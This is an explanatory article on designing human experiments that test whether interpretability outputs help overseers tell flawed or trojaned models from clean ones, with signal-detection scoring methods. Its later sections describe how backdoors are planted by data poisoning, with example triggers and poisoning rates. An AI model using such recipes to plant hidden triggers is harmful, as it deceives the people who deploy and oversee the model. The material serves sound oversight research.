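# Testing whether interpretability outputs help people detect flaws in AI models

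## What is being tested, and why showing an explanation is not enough

Interpretability research tries to make the workings of trained machine learning models visible to people. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model gives good answers, but nobody writes down the rules the model ends up following. A model can therefore score well on its tests and still have a flaw. It may rely on an accidental pattern in its training data, or contain a backdoor that someone put there on purpose. Interpretability methods represent part of the model's inner workings as a heat map, a picture or text, in the hope that people will notice flaws that don't show up in the test scores.

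Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers may need explanations to do this job, but that explanations "do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention". Testing whether a particular output helps requires an experiment in which some overseers receive it, others don't, and researchers compare how accurately the two groups tell flawed models from sound ones.

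### What the methods show people

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents such maps for two image classifiers that both recognised horses very well. The method passes the model's output score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output score. For one classifier, a neural network, the highest scores were on the horse and rider. For the other, an older kind of model, they were in the lower left corner of the photograph, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older model's score for "horse" fell markedly, and when they pasted one onto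 a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Feature visualisation creates images that a network responds to strongly, without needing a particular photograph. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gradually changed random noise until a network responded to it strongly as, say, a banana. When they did this for dumbbells, the pictures included a muscular arm attached to the dumbbell. They guessed that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. *Feature Visualization* (2017) later provided such images for every channel, the basic unit of a layer, in the image network GoogLeNet.

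Concept scores let the user choose which concept to test. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. To test whether stripes matter to the answer "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activity on the two sets, which gives a direction in that activity that represents "striped". For each zebra picture, the method then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score. The concept score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would. Any random set of pictures also gives a direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and drop concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from one half. They found that stripes mattered to the answer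 "zebra". They also found that arms mattered to the answer "dumbbell", which agrees with the earlier pictures.

For language models, the interpretability output is usually words. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only some text, and a person or another model then writes a short label for each feature, such as "plural nouns". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that produces longer text directly from the activity. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description gave "rabbit" as the coming rhyme before the model reached the end of the line.

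### From an output to a better verdict

An interpretability output improves oversight only if it reflects the model, the person reads it correctly, and that reading improves their judgment of the model. Each condition can fail separately. All three held for the horse classifier, since the tag did drive its answers, the researchers saw the heatmap highlight it, and they rejected a model whose test scores looked excellent.

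An interpretability output can look convincing while barely reflecting the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, which destroys everything the network has learned, and drew the attribution maps again. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced very similar images. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the check. A person shown one of the failing maps for a photo of a bird might correctly see that it outlines the bird and approve the model. That verdict may be right, but the map doesn't justify it, because it would have outlined the bird just as neatly for a broken model.

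In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found a related problem with feature visualisations. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how a network handles cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. But networks that nobody had tampered with processed synthetic images along largely different paths from natural ones.

A second language model usually writes the text descriptions, so they may reflect its own knowledge rather than what is in the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on factual questions, for instance about a country's currency. As a control, the describing model received the original text and the question but not the other model's activity. For one version of Llama 3.1, the control and the better method each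 answered 64% of the questions correctly, and the other method answered 38%. In further experiments, where the describing model knew things that the model under study did not, it often filled in answers from its own knowledge. A description can therefore be fluent and true without giving an overseer any information about the model under study. Anthropic reports that descriptions from its newer method sometimes include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Its researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation.

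People can also miss a flaw that an accurate output reveals. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network that had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers, so the heat maps that highlighted the padding were accurate. Yet people who inspected the maps for all twenty kinds of object did not notice the flaw. It became apparent only after an algorithm had sorted the maps into clusters.

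Kim and colleagues showed attribution maps to 50 people and asked them what mattered more to the network. They answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Either the maps misrepresented the networks or the people misread the maps, and the experiment doesn't show which. Labels can mislead people in a different way. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labelled by hand and found only 235 distinct labels, with "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Every one of those labels may be true, but a reader who thinks "plural nouns" identifies a single feature will be mistaken.

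Finally, even a faithful output read by a competent overseer may not improve the overseer's verdict. The overseer may already know what the output shows. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which showing people the model's confidence helped them make decisions with AI about as much as dedicated explanations did. The overseer may also draw the wrong conclusion from a true observation. The clustering of horse pictures showed that the older classifier also relied on wooden hurdles and other things associated with riding. This may not be a flaw, since horses do appear near hurdles. An overseer who treats all reliance on context as a defect will reject many usable models, and a clearer map could make that overseer's verdicts worse.

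### Faithfulness scores and satisfied users

Much of the field measures faithfulness instead, which is easier. Faithfulness metrics estimate how closely an output matches what the model computes, and they need no human participants. This is appealing because human studies are expensive and, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds, an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in the field where the model is used. But these metrics measure only whether the output reflects the model. *XALIGN* (2026) treats faithfulness as necessary but not as a guarantee that people can act on the explanation.

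Automatic scores can overstate how well a label describes a feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "Tom" only when "Hello" comes before it. If "Tom" appears in the dataset only after "Hello", the labelling procedure will probably leave this condition out of the label, and the label will still get a perfect score because the scoring procedure uses the same data.

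Chen and colleagues would rather treat interpretability methods as doctors treat diagnostic instruments. An X-ray is good for finding fractures, but doctors don't expect it to show a patient's general health. On this view, "debugging" is too vague a purpose to test, and researchers should instead test whether a method reveals a specific flaw, such as a model detecting tennis rackets by the presence of a player. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, would keep automatic metrics but first check that they predict how well people do at a specific task. This is sensible, but researchers would still have to run human experiments to check the metrics, even if they could run fewer later.

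Asking users whether an explanation helped is even easier, but it is a worse test. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) traces the habit of measuring trust to developers who wanted people to adopt their systems. An explanation designed to raise trust can succeed by hiding how poor the system is. Users' confidence is also a weak measure. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

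Davis and colleagues recommend a randomised comparison in which everyone does the same task with the same model, and chance decides who also gets the explanation. If the two groups perform alike, they count the claim of usefulness as refuted. That is too quick for a small study, which may have missed a modest benefit, but the comparison is the right one. It also fits what regulators want from oversight. Guidance from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". An output that changes no verdicts has no such impact, even if it scores well on faithfulness.

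### Why flaws found are only half the count

An overseer who must either flag a model or pass it can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Overseer flags the model | Overseer passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model | Hit | Miss |
| Clean model | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A test of whether heat maps help overseers detect flawed models needs to include clean models too, because an overseer who flags every model will catch all the flawed ones. Suppose one group of overseers flags 12 of 20 flawed models without heat maps, and another group flags 16 with them. If the first group also flags 4 of 20 clean models and the second flags 8, both groups have judged 28 of the 40 models correctly. The maps have made people more suspicious but no better at telling flawed models from clean ones, and a warning that many models are flawed might have had the same effect. If the second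 group had flagged only 4 clean models, its 16 hits would be good evidence that the maps help.

Clean models are easy to leave out of a test, because catching a flaw makes a better story than correctly accepting a sound model. People caught the flaw in the horse classifier, but that case doesn't show how many sound classifiers they would have rejected under the same scrutiny. The protocol in *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes a task in which people look for the cause of a model's errors, with and without an explanation, but every item contains an error. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which participants chose the trigger of a trojan from eight options. A trojan is a planted flaw that makes a network give a wrong answer when a particular feature appears. The competition tests whether an output helps people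 name a flaw they know is there, but not whether it would help them notice a flaw or lead them to imagine one in a clean network.

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse such decisions in psychology. It applies when someone must decide between two states of the world on inconclusive evidence. Overseers face this problem because clean models sometimes produce odd-looking outputs and flawed ones often produce ordinary ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses the theory to separate people's sensitivity, which is how well they can detect errors, from their threshold, which is how much evidence they need before reporting one. In the example above, only the threshold had changed. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in the same terms, with overseers gathering cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in. The cues therefore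 have to be available, and people have to notice them and interpret them correctly. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied the theory in two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted.

Real flaws come in degrees. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) extends signal detection theory so that an event can count partly as a hit and partly as a miss. A study with planted flaws can mostly avoid this complication by making its flawed models clearly flawed.

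Forensic science has faced the same measurement problem. A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person and decides whether the same finger made both. The patterns are ambiguous, and ordinary casework rarely reveals for certain whether the examiner was right. A conviction does not confirm the match, since the examiner's testimony may have contributed to it. A laboratory therefore cannot calculate its error rate from the number of matches it reports, just as researchers cannot calculate an interpretability method's error rate from a list of the flaws found with it.

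The remedy is a proficiency test, in which examiners judge material whose origin is known to the test-giver, including prints that come from different people. The test can be declared, so that examiners know they are being tested, or blind, so that the material reaches them as ordinary work. Interpretability researchers can also know the right answer in advance if they use models with planted flaws, mixed with clean ones. But planted flaws may not resemble those that arise by accident. Casper and colleagues expect that many real bugs will not look like trojans, and they call finding trojans a basic sanity check.

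## Choosing the participants' task and scoring it

Once experimenters have models with and without planted flaws, they must decide what to ask participants about those models, and that choice limits what the study can show.

| Task | What the participant does | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Flags or passes each model | Sensitivity and threshold, if the set includes clean models | Whether the person found the real flaw |
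| Deployment rating | Rates how willing they are to deploy each model | Sensitivity at several thresholds at once | Whether the person found the real flaw |
| Choice from a list | Picks the flaw from several options | How well people tell one flaw from another | Whether they would have noticed any flaw |
| Free naming | Describes the flaw in their own words | Whether people can find a flaw without hints | How much lucky guessing contributed, unless wrong guesses cost something |
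| Single outputs | Accepts or rejects one answer at a time | How well people catch wrong answers | Whether they understand what is wrong with the model |

### Yes/no verdicts

A yes/no verdict is close to the decision an overseer makes in practice, and signal detection theory provides two numbers for scoring such verdicts. The theory assumes that each model arouses some amount of suspicion in the overseer, who flags the model if that amount exceeds a threshold. Flawed models arouse more suspicion on average, but the amounts vary, so some clean models look worse than some flawed ones. The first number, sensitivity (d'), is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed models and the average for clean ones. The second, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

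Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are enough to calculate both numbers:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, or bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to flag models, and a negative c means the overseer flags them readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that some authors omit the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses this meaning, so a study should print the formula it used.

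In the earlier example, overseers without heat maps flagged 60% of the flawed models and 20% of the clean ones. Since 20% of the clean models aroused enough suspicion to be flagged, the threshold for flagging must lie 0.842 standard deviations above the clean models' average suspicion. Since 60% of the flawed models were flagged, it must lie 0.253 standard deviations below the flawed models' average. The two averages are therefore 1.095 standard deviations apart, so d' is about 1.10. The threshold is 0.29 standard deviations above the midpoint between the averages, so c is +0.29.

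With heat maps, the overseers flagged 80% of the flawed models and 40% of the clean ones. The threshold lies 0.253 above the clean average and 0.842 below the flawed average. The distance between the averages, d', is still 1.095, but c dropped to −0.29, which confirms that the heat maps only made people more suspicious. If hits had risen to 80% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, d' would have risen to 1.68.

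| | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without heat maps | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| Heat maps that only raise suspicion | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Heat maps that improve discernment | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

A lower threshold for reporting a flaw can be desirable when missing one would do great harm. The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of error is.

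Fingerprint examiners provide a real example of a difference in sensitivity. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) gave 44 experts and 44 untrained people 24 difficult pairs of prints each. The hit rate, the share of matching pairs correctly judged to come from the same finger, was 77% for experts and 70% for novices. The false-alarm rate was 12% for experts and 52% for novices. Calculated from the pooled counts, d' is about 1.92 for the experts and 0.48 for the novices. A study using only matching prints would have missed most of the experts' advantage.

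In the heat-map example, the percentage of correct verdicts and d' lead to the same conclusion only because of the numbers chosen. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) includes an example in which they differ. Two people try to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces (the hit rate) and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones (the false-alarm rate). The other has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. The first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so the first seems to have the better memory, but d' is about 2 for both. The second person says "old" more readily. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate doesn't solve the problem, because that difference also changes when only the threshold for saying "old" moves.

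There is good evidence that decision aids can shift people's thresholds in this way. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation. Compared with no help, the recommendation alone lowered the threshold (c) by 0.19, and the recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The kind of help had no significant effect on sensitivity (d'), but each person judged only 20 sets, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. People who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their threshold.

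Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a larger shift in the threshold of AI auditors. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and half of the recommendations broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks the recommending system had supposedly made. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the most elaborate account raised the share of correct recommendations that the auditors rejected from 39% to 60% and lowered c from −0.94 to −1.58. The auditors caught nearly all the real errors either way. Neither experiment used interpretability outputs, but both used explanatory material of a kind that people expect to improve oversight, and the material moved the threshold in both.

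Some of the clean models should look suspicious. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones that people have to catch. The equivalent in an interpretability study would be a clean model whose heat maps look odd. Such models make the test harder, but without them an overseer could score well by flagging anything unusual.

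The threshold can also drift during a session. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually the inspectors can still recognise faults but have become more reluctant to report them. People who judge dozens of models in a row may drift in the same way. If everyone judges the first half without the tool and the second half with it, the drift will look like an effect of the tool.

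### Hit rates of 1 and false-alarm rates of 0

An overseer who flags all 10 flawed models and none of the 10 clean ones has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0. The formulas can't be used with these rates, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the number of flawed and clean models. The rates become 10.5/11 and 0.5/11, or about 0.955 and 0.045, and d' is 3.38.

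According to Stanislaw and Todorov, supporters of this correction apply it to every participant, including those without extreme rates. If each overseer judges 20 flawed and 20 clean models at the rates in the heat-map example, the correction lowers d' from 1.10 to 1.03 in both groups, so the comparison between them doesn't change. A common alternative, which Robson and colleagues used, corrects only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of flawed or clean models. It is easier to explain, but it gives biased estimates of sensitivity and seems to work less well than the log-linear method.

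Either correction is a guess about what would have happened with more trials, and the guess depends on how many trials there were. With the log-linear correction, a perfect score on 5 flawed and 5 clean models gives a d' of 2.77. On 10 of each it gives 3.38, and on 20 of each 3.96. A group that judges more models can therefore appear more sensitive than another group when both are perfect. Wixted advises researchers who see many extreme rates to fix the procedure, since the task is probably too easy or has too few trials, and to correct only the few extreme rates that remain.

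This problem weakens one part of the result from Chen and colleagues. Auditors given the most elaborate accounts rejected every faulty recommendation, so the correction determined z(H). The rise in false alarms is solid, but the data can't show precisely how sensitivity changed. The test was also too easy to reveal any improvement in catching errors.

Experimenters sometimes avoid extreme rates by pooling everyone's answers before calculating d'. This works only if the participants have similar thresholds. If the two people in Wixted's example each judged the same number of faces, their pooled rates would be 91% hits and 33% false alarms, for a d' of 1.78, although each person has a d' of about 2. A tool that makes some people much more suspicious and leaves others unchanged would seem to reduce sensitivity in pooled data. Calculating d' for each person and then averaging is safer.

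### Deployment ratings and ROC curves

Participants can rate each model on a scale, say from 1 ("certainly fit to deploy") to 6 ("certainly flawed"). This takes hardly any more time than a yes/no verdict, which records only which side of the participant's threshold the model fell on. The experimenters can then calculate hit and false-alarm rates at progressively lower thresholds, first counting only a 6 as a flag, then 5 and 6, then 4 to 6, and so on. A six-point scale gives five pairs of rates.

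In *Rating Experiment*, Tan and Pizlo (2005) work through data from a memory experiment of this kind, in which people rated how sure they were that they had seen an item before. The table below gives their figures as percentages, where "seen before" corresponds to "flawed".

| Ratings that count as a flag | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | +1.58 |
| 5 and 6 | 38% | 12% | 0.88 | +0.74 |
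| 4 to 6 | 58% | 24% | 0.91 | +0.25 |
| 3 to 6 | 74% | 40% | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| 2 to 6 | 94% | 70% | 1.05 | −1.05 |

The hit rate runs from 13% to 94% while d' hardly changes. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates and joining the points gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Someone who can't tell flawed models from clean ones produces a diagonal line, because their hit and false-alarm rates are equal. The better someone can tell them apart, the closer the curve gets to the top left corner, where the person flags every flawed model and no clean ones.

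The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. The area is the probability that the overseer finds a randomly chosen flawed model more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Joining the five points above and the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.73. This slightly underestimates the true area, since the real curve bulges above the straight lines. A smooth curve based on two bell curves gives about 0.75. If the bell curves have the same width, a d' of 1.10 corresponds to an area of 0.78, and a d' of 1.68 to 0.88.

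Robson and colleagues used a 12-point scale in their fingerprint experiment, and counted ratings of 7 or more as "same finger" when they needed a yes/no verdict. They consider such scales more sensitive than yes/no answers, but warn that examiners may not have one in ordinary casework. This limitation matters less for a study of interpretability tools, whose first aim is to measure what the tool adds. Researchers can also use the ratings to measure overconfidence.

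Experimenters who want to measure detection should ask participants whether the model has a flaw, or tell them exactly which kinds of flaw make a model unfit to deploy. If the scale only asks whether they would deploy the model, a person may notice that a horse classifier relies on hurdles, decide that this is harmless, and rate it fit to deploy. Experimenters should also compare ROC curves with and without the tool, not just the average ratings of flawed models. A tool that makes people one point more suspicious of flawed and clean models alike raises that average but leaves the ROC curve much the same.

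### When suspicion varies more for flawed models

The formula for d' assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for both flawed and clean models, and that the two curves have the same width (the equal-variance assumption). If the widths differ, d' changes when only the threshold moves, which it was meant to avoid. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected ROC curves from laboratory experiments and several practical fields of diagnosis, and the ratio of the two widths varied between them. The assumption may well fail here because some planted flaws will be glaring and others nearly invisible, which could make suspicion vary more among flawed models than among clean ones.

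This could reverse the conclusion about the heat maps. Suppose the standard deviation of overseers' suspicion is 1.5 times as large for flawed models as for clean ones. Overseers who start with 60% hits and 20% false alarms, and who only lower their threshold until they flag 40% of the clean models, would then reach about 74% hits. Overseers who reached 80% instead would have become somewhat better at telling flawed models from clean ones, even though d' is 1.10 in both conditions. The area under their ROC curve would have risen from about 0.75 to 0.80.

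Ratings can be used to tell which account is true, but yes/no verdicts can't, because they give only a single pair of rates. The experimenters plot the z of each hit rate against the z of the matching false-alarm rate. The points should fall roughly on a straight line, and its slope, s, is the width of the clean curve divided by the width of the flawed one. A slope of 1 supports the equal-variance assumption. The slope is about 1.05 in the data from Tan and Pizlo, so d' is a reasonable measure there. In the imaginary case above, the slope would be 0.67.

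If the slope is clearly different from 1, the usual replacement is a measure called d_a, which divides the distance between the two averages by a kind of average of the two widths:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

When s is 1, this measure equals d'. In the imaginary case, it rises from 0.96 to 1.19. Wixted considers the area under the ROC curve often more robust for practical purposes, because it can be calculated directly from the ratings without assuming bell curves. Since even the simplest comparison of two conditions may depend on the widths of the curves, a study with room for only one question per model should ask for a rating.

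### Judging single outputs

Participants can judge a model's answers one at a time, perhaps with a heat map for each, instead of judging the whole model. The same formulas apply, with a wrong answer in place of a flawed model. Langer and colleagues would have overseers look for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. This format needs fewer models, since one model can supply hundreds of trials, while judging whole models takes a new model for every trial.

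*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 such judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with an AI system, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the system was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. If rejecting the AI's answer counts as a flag, those rates give a d' of only about 0.43, with a c of −0.63. The 80% figure alone would overstate how well people detected the AI's errors, because they were mostly just reluctant to change their minds. In one of the datasets, expert dermatologists were no more accurate when the AI system explained its diagnosis than when it only stated it.

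People can score well at judging single outputs without understanding the model. A person who can see that a photograph shows a car will reject the answer "horse" without looking at the heat map. The horse classifier that relied on a source tag was right about nearly all the horse pictures, so an overseer who accepted its answers would have scored well and missed the flaw. Unfairness is even harder to detect from single outputs, because each decision of a biased model may look defensible and the bias may appear only across many decisions. Asking participants to judge single outputs suits studies of whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes as they happen. If the aim is to decide whether a model should be used at all, experimenters need participants' verdicts on whole models.

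### Choosing the flaw from a list

In a forced-choice task, participants must choose between options, one of which is always correct. The simplest version shows a flawed model and a clean one side by side and asks which is flawed. Participants pick the more suspicious of the two, so they don't need a threshold for calling a model flawed. If they don't favour one side of the screen, the percentage correct is a fair measure of sensitivity, and in theory it equals the area under the ROC curve from a rating task. Wixted recommends this design to researchers who want to avoid arguments about measurement. However, real overseers seldom have a clean version of the model for comparison.

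Asking participants to choose from a list of possible flaws works on the same principle, except that every model tested is flawed and the options are flaws. The trojan competition used this format, with eight options. Without clean models there is no false-alarm rate (F), so the formula d' = z(H) − z(F) can't be used. Substituting the percentage correct for H and the percentage wrong for F would be a mistake, because both describe the same trials.

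The percentage correct is also hard to compare between lists of different lengths, since guessing gives 50% with two options and 12.5% with eight. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, give the formula that converts it into d'. For m options and a proportion P of correct answers:

P = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a point, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x. The first factor gives the chance that the true flaw seems plausible to degree x, and the second gives the chance that all m − 1 wrong options seem less plausible than that. Integrating the product over all values of x gives the chance that the true flaw seems the most plausible. The equation has no simple solution for d', so people look d' up in a table or search for it by computer, for example with psyphy's *dprime.mAFC* (2023),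 a function for the statistics language R.

When participants answer 50% of questions correctly, d' (a measure of sensitivity) is 0 with two options, 0.84 with four, and 1.34 with eight. An overseer who picks the right flaw half the time is therefore doing considerably better with eight options than with two, where guessing would give the same score.

The conversion assumes that people have no favourite options and find all the wrong options equally tempting. Lists of flaws often violate the second assumption. If people can dismiss four of the eight options as implausible before they see anything of the model, guessing among the other four gives them 25% correct, which the formula converts to a d' of about 0.55. Experimenters can guard against this by making each option the right answer equally often and by giving the same list to a group that doesn't see the interpretability output. Only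 the difference between the groups' scores is evidence that the output helped.

Choosing from a list of flaws, even a well-made one, doesn't test detection, so a d' of 1.34 from a list does not show better detection than a d' of 1.10 from yes/no verdicts. Experimenters can partly test detection by adding clean models to the set and "none of these" to the list. They then score the task in two steps. First, they count the choice of any flaw as a flag, which is a hit if the model is flawed and a false alarm if it is clean. Then they check whether each hit named the right flaw.

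### Naming the flaw and giving the reason

Asking people to describe the flaw in their own words is the most realistic way to test whether an output helps them find it, since real overseers aren't given a list of possible flaws. It is also the easiest task to score badly, because someone who writes down ten suspicions will name the true flaw more often than someone who writes down one, even if both know equally little. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same problem in research on hypnosis. Hypnotised people sometimes recall more but also report more things that weren't there, so they may be more willing to mention doubtful items without remembering any better. Feature labels could likewise increase the number of correctly named flaws just by prompting overseers to guess more.

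Wrong guesses should therefore lose points. One way to set the deduction is to ask some people to guess the flaw knowing only what the model is for, and measure how often they are right. If they are right with probability g, deducting g/(1 − g) points for each wrong guess gives blind guessing an average score of zero. For example, if 20% of blind guesses are right, each wrong guess should lose a quarter of a point, because 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. The same deduction applies to every flaw that someone names in a clean model. A person with a vague hunch still has to decide whether to risk a guess, so their threshold for guessing still has some effect on their score. Allowing everyone exactly one guess per model makes the groups easier to compare, though the experimenters learn less about what people considered.

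Asking participants to name the flaw in their own words also shows whether they rejected a model for the right reason, which a yes/no verdict can't show. Someone might reject the horse classifier because the heat map looked blurry and never notice the source tag. This would count as a hit under yes/no scoring, but the person would probably have rejected a clean model with a blurry heat map too, and their reason wouldn't help anyone repair the model. Chen and colleagues recorded a "right-reason hit" only when an auditor rejected a faulty recommendation and named the requirement it broke. In their experiment, 98.1% of hits passed this check, which shows that the auditors weren't catching errors merely by rejecting nearly everything. The share could be far lower with subtler flaws.

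A hit should count in full only if the stated reason is right. Suppose overseers flag 16 of 20 flawed models and 8 of 20 clean ones, both with and without feature labels. They give the right reason for 5 of the 16 hits without the labels and for 12 with them. Sensitivity hasn't changed, but the labels have helped overseers identify the flaws. If wrong-reason hits earn half a point, the scores for the flawed models are 10.5 without labels and 14 with them. Half a point is arbitrary, so researchers should choose the fraction before they see the data and report the two kinds of hit separately.

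Researchers shouldn't use the reduced hit rate to calculate d', because it counts only hits with the right reason, while the false alarm rate counts every false alarm whatever the reason. Someone who flags 40% of all models at random, always for the wrong reason, would have no full hits and a false alarm rate of 40%. The formula would then give a strongly negative d', as if this person could tell flawed models from clean ones but had mixed up the answers. Calculating d' from plain verdicts would correctly give 0.

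The reasons people give for false alarms can also show what misled them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, auditors explained about 60% of their false alarms on reviews without restaurant names by saying they couldn't tell which restaurant the review described. When the researchers added the names, that explanation disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. Two people who sorted a sample of the stated reasons into categories agreed closely, so written reasons can be scored reliably. An auditor's stated reason may still differ from the real cause of the verdict.

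One session can combine several of these tasks if participants first rate how sure they are that the model is flawed, then describe the flaw they suspect, and only then see a list of eight options. If they saw the list first, their descriptions would mostly repeat it, and they would look for those flaws in every later model. For the same reason, it is best to show the lists only after participants have rated and described all the models.

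## Preparing flawed models, clean models and comparison conditions

Experimenters have to check that each planted flaw took hold and that the clean models lack it, because otherwise the answer key is wrong and the scores are meaningless. Researchers who study language models often call a model with a planted flaw a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed.

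### Trojans made by data poisoning

Experimenters usually plant a trojan by poisoning the training data. They change a small share of the examples so that a chosen trigger appears with a wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans this way in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). They started with a trained network and trained it further for two passes over the altered data.

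Four of the triggers were patches. The researchers pasted a small picture, such as a smiley, into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label of those images, to "bullfrog" for the smiley. They varied the patch's colours and position and blurred its edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to react to any sharp-edged square. Four other triggers were styles, for which they repainted one image in 3,000 in the texture of something else, such as elephant skin. The last four were ordinary objects, and for these they changed only the labels. They used a separate program to find training images that already contained a fork, for example, and relabelled about one image in 1,500 as "cicada".

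They then put each trigger into images from outside the training set and counted how often the network gave the planted wrong answer.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley turns any image into "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Elephant skin turns any image into "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | A fork turns any image into "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

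The same count on a clean network shows whether it is free of the flaw, since a clean network should almost never label a picture with a fork as a cicada. The clean network should also go through the two extra passes of training, but on unaltered data. The poisoned network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points, and if only flawed networks lose accuracy, participants may identify them by their errors on ordinary images.

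These checks catch real errors. NIST, the US standards agency, trains large sets of image classifiers for people who write trojan-detection software. One set, *trojan detection software challenge round 4 train dataset*, holds 1,008 classifiers of invented traffic signs, half of them poisoned. NIST later told users that a software bug had left four models in an earlier set without a trigger, although the key listed them as poisoned. A human study has far fewer models, so such errors would do more damage. If two of 20 "flawed" models were really clean, an overseer who judged every model correctly would appear to have missed both, and the overseer's d', with the log-linear correction, would fall from 3.96 to 3.16. A sensible precaution is to set minimum standards before the study and drop the models that fail them. The leftover models in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* include some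 that missed the required accuracy or trojan success rate.

### Spurious cues and the reliance score

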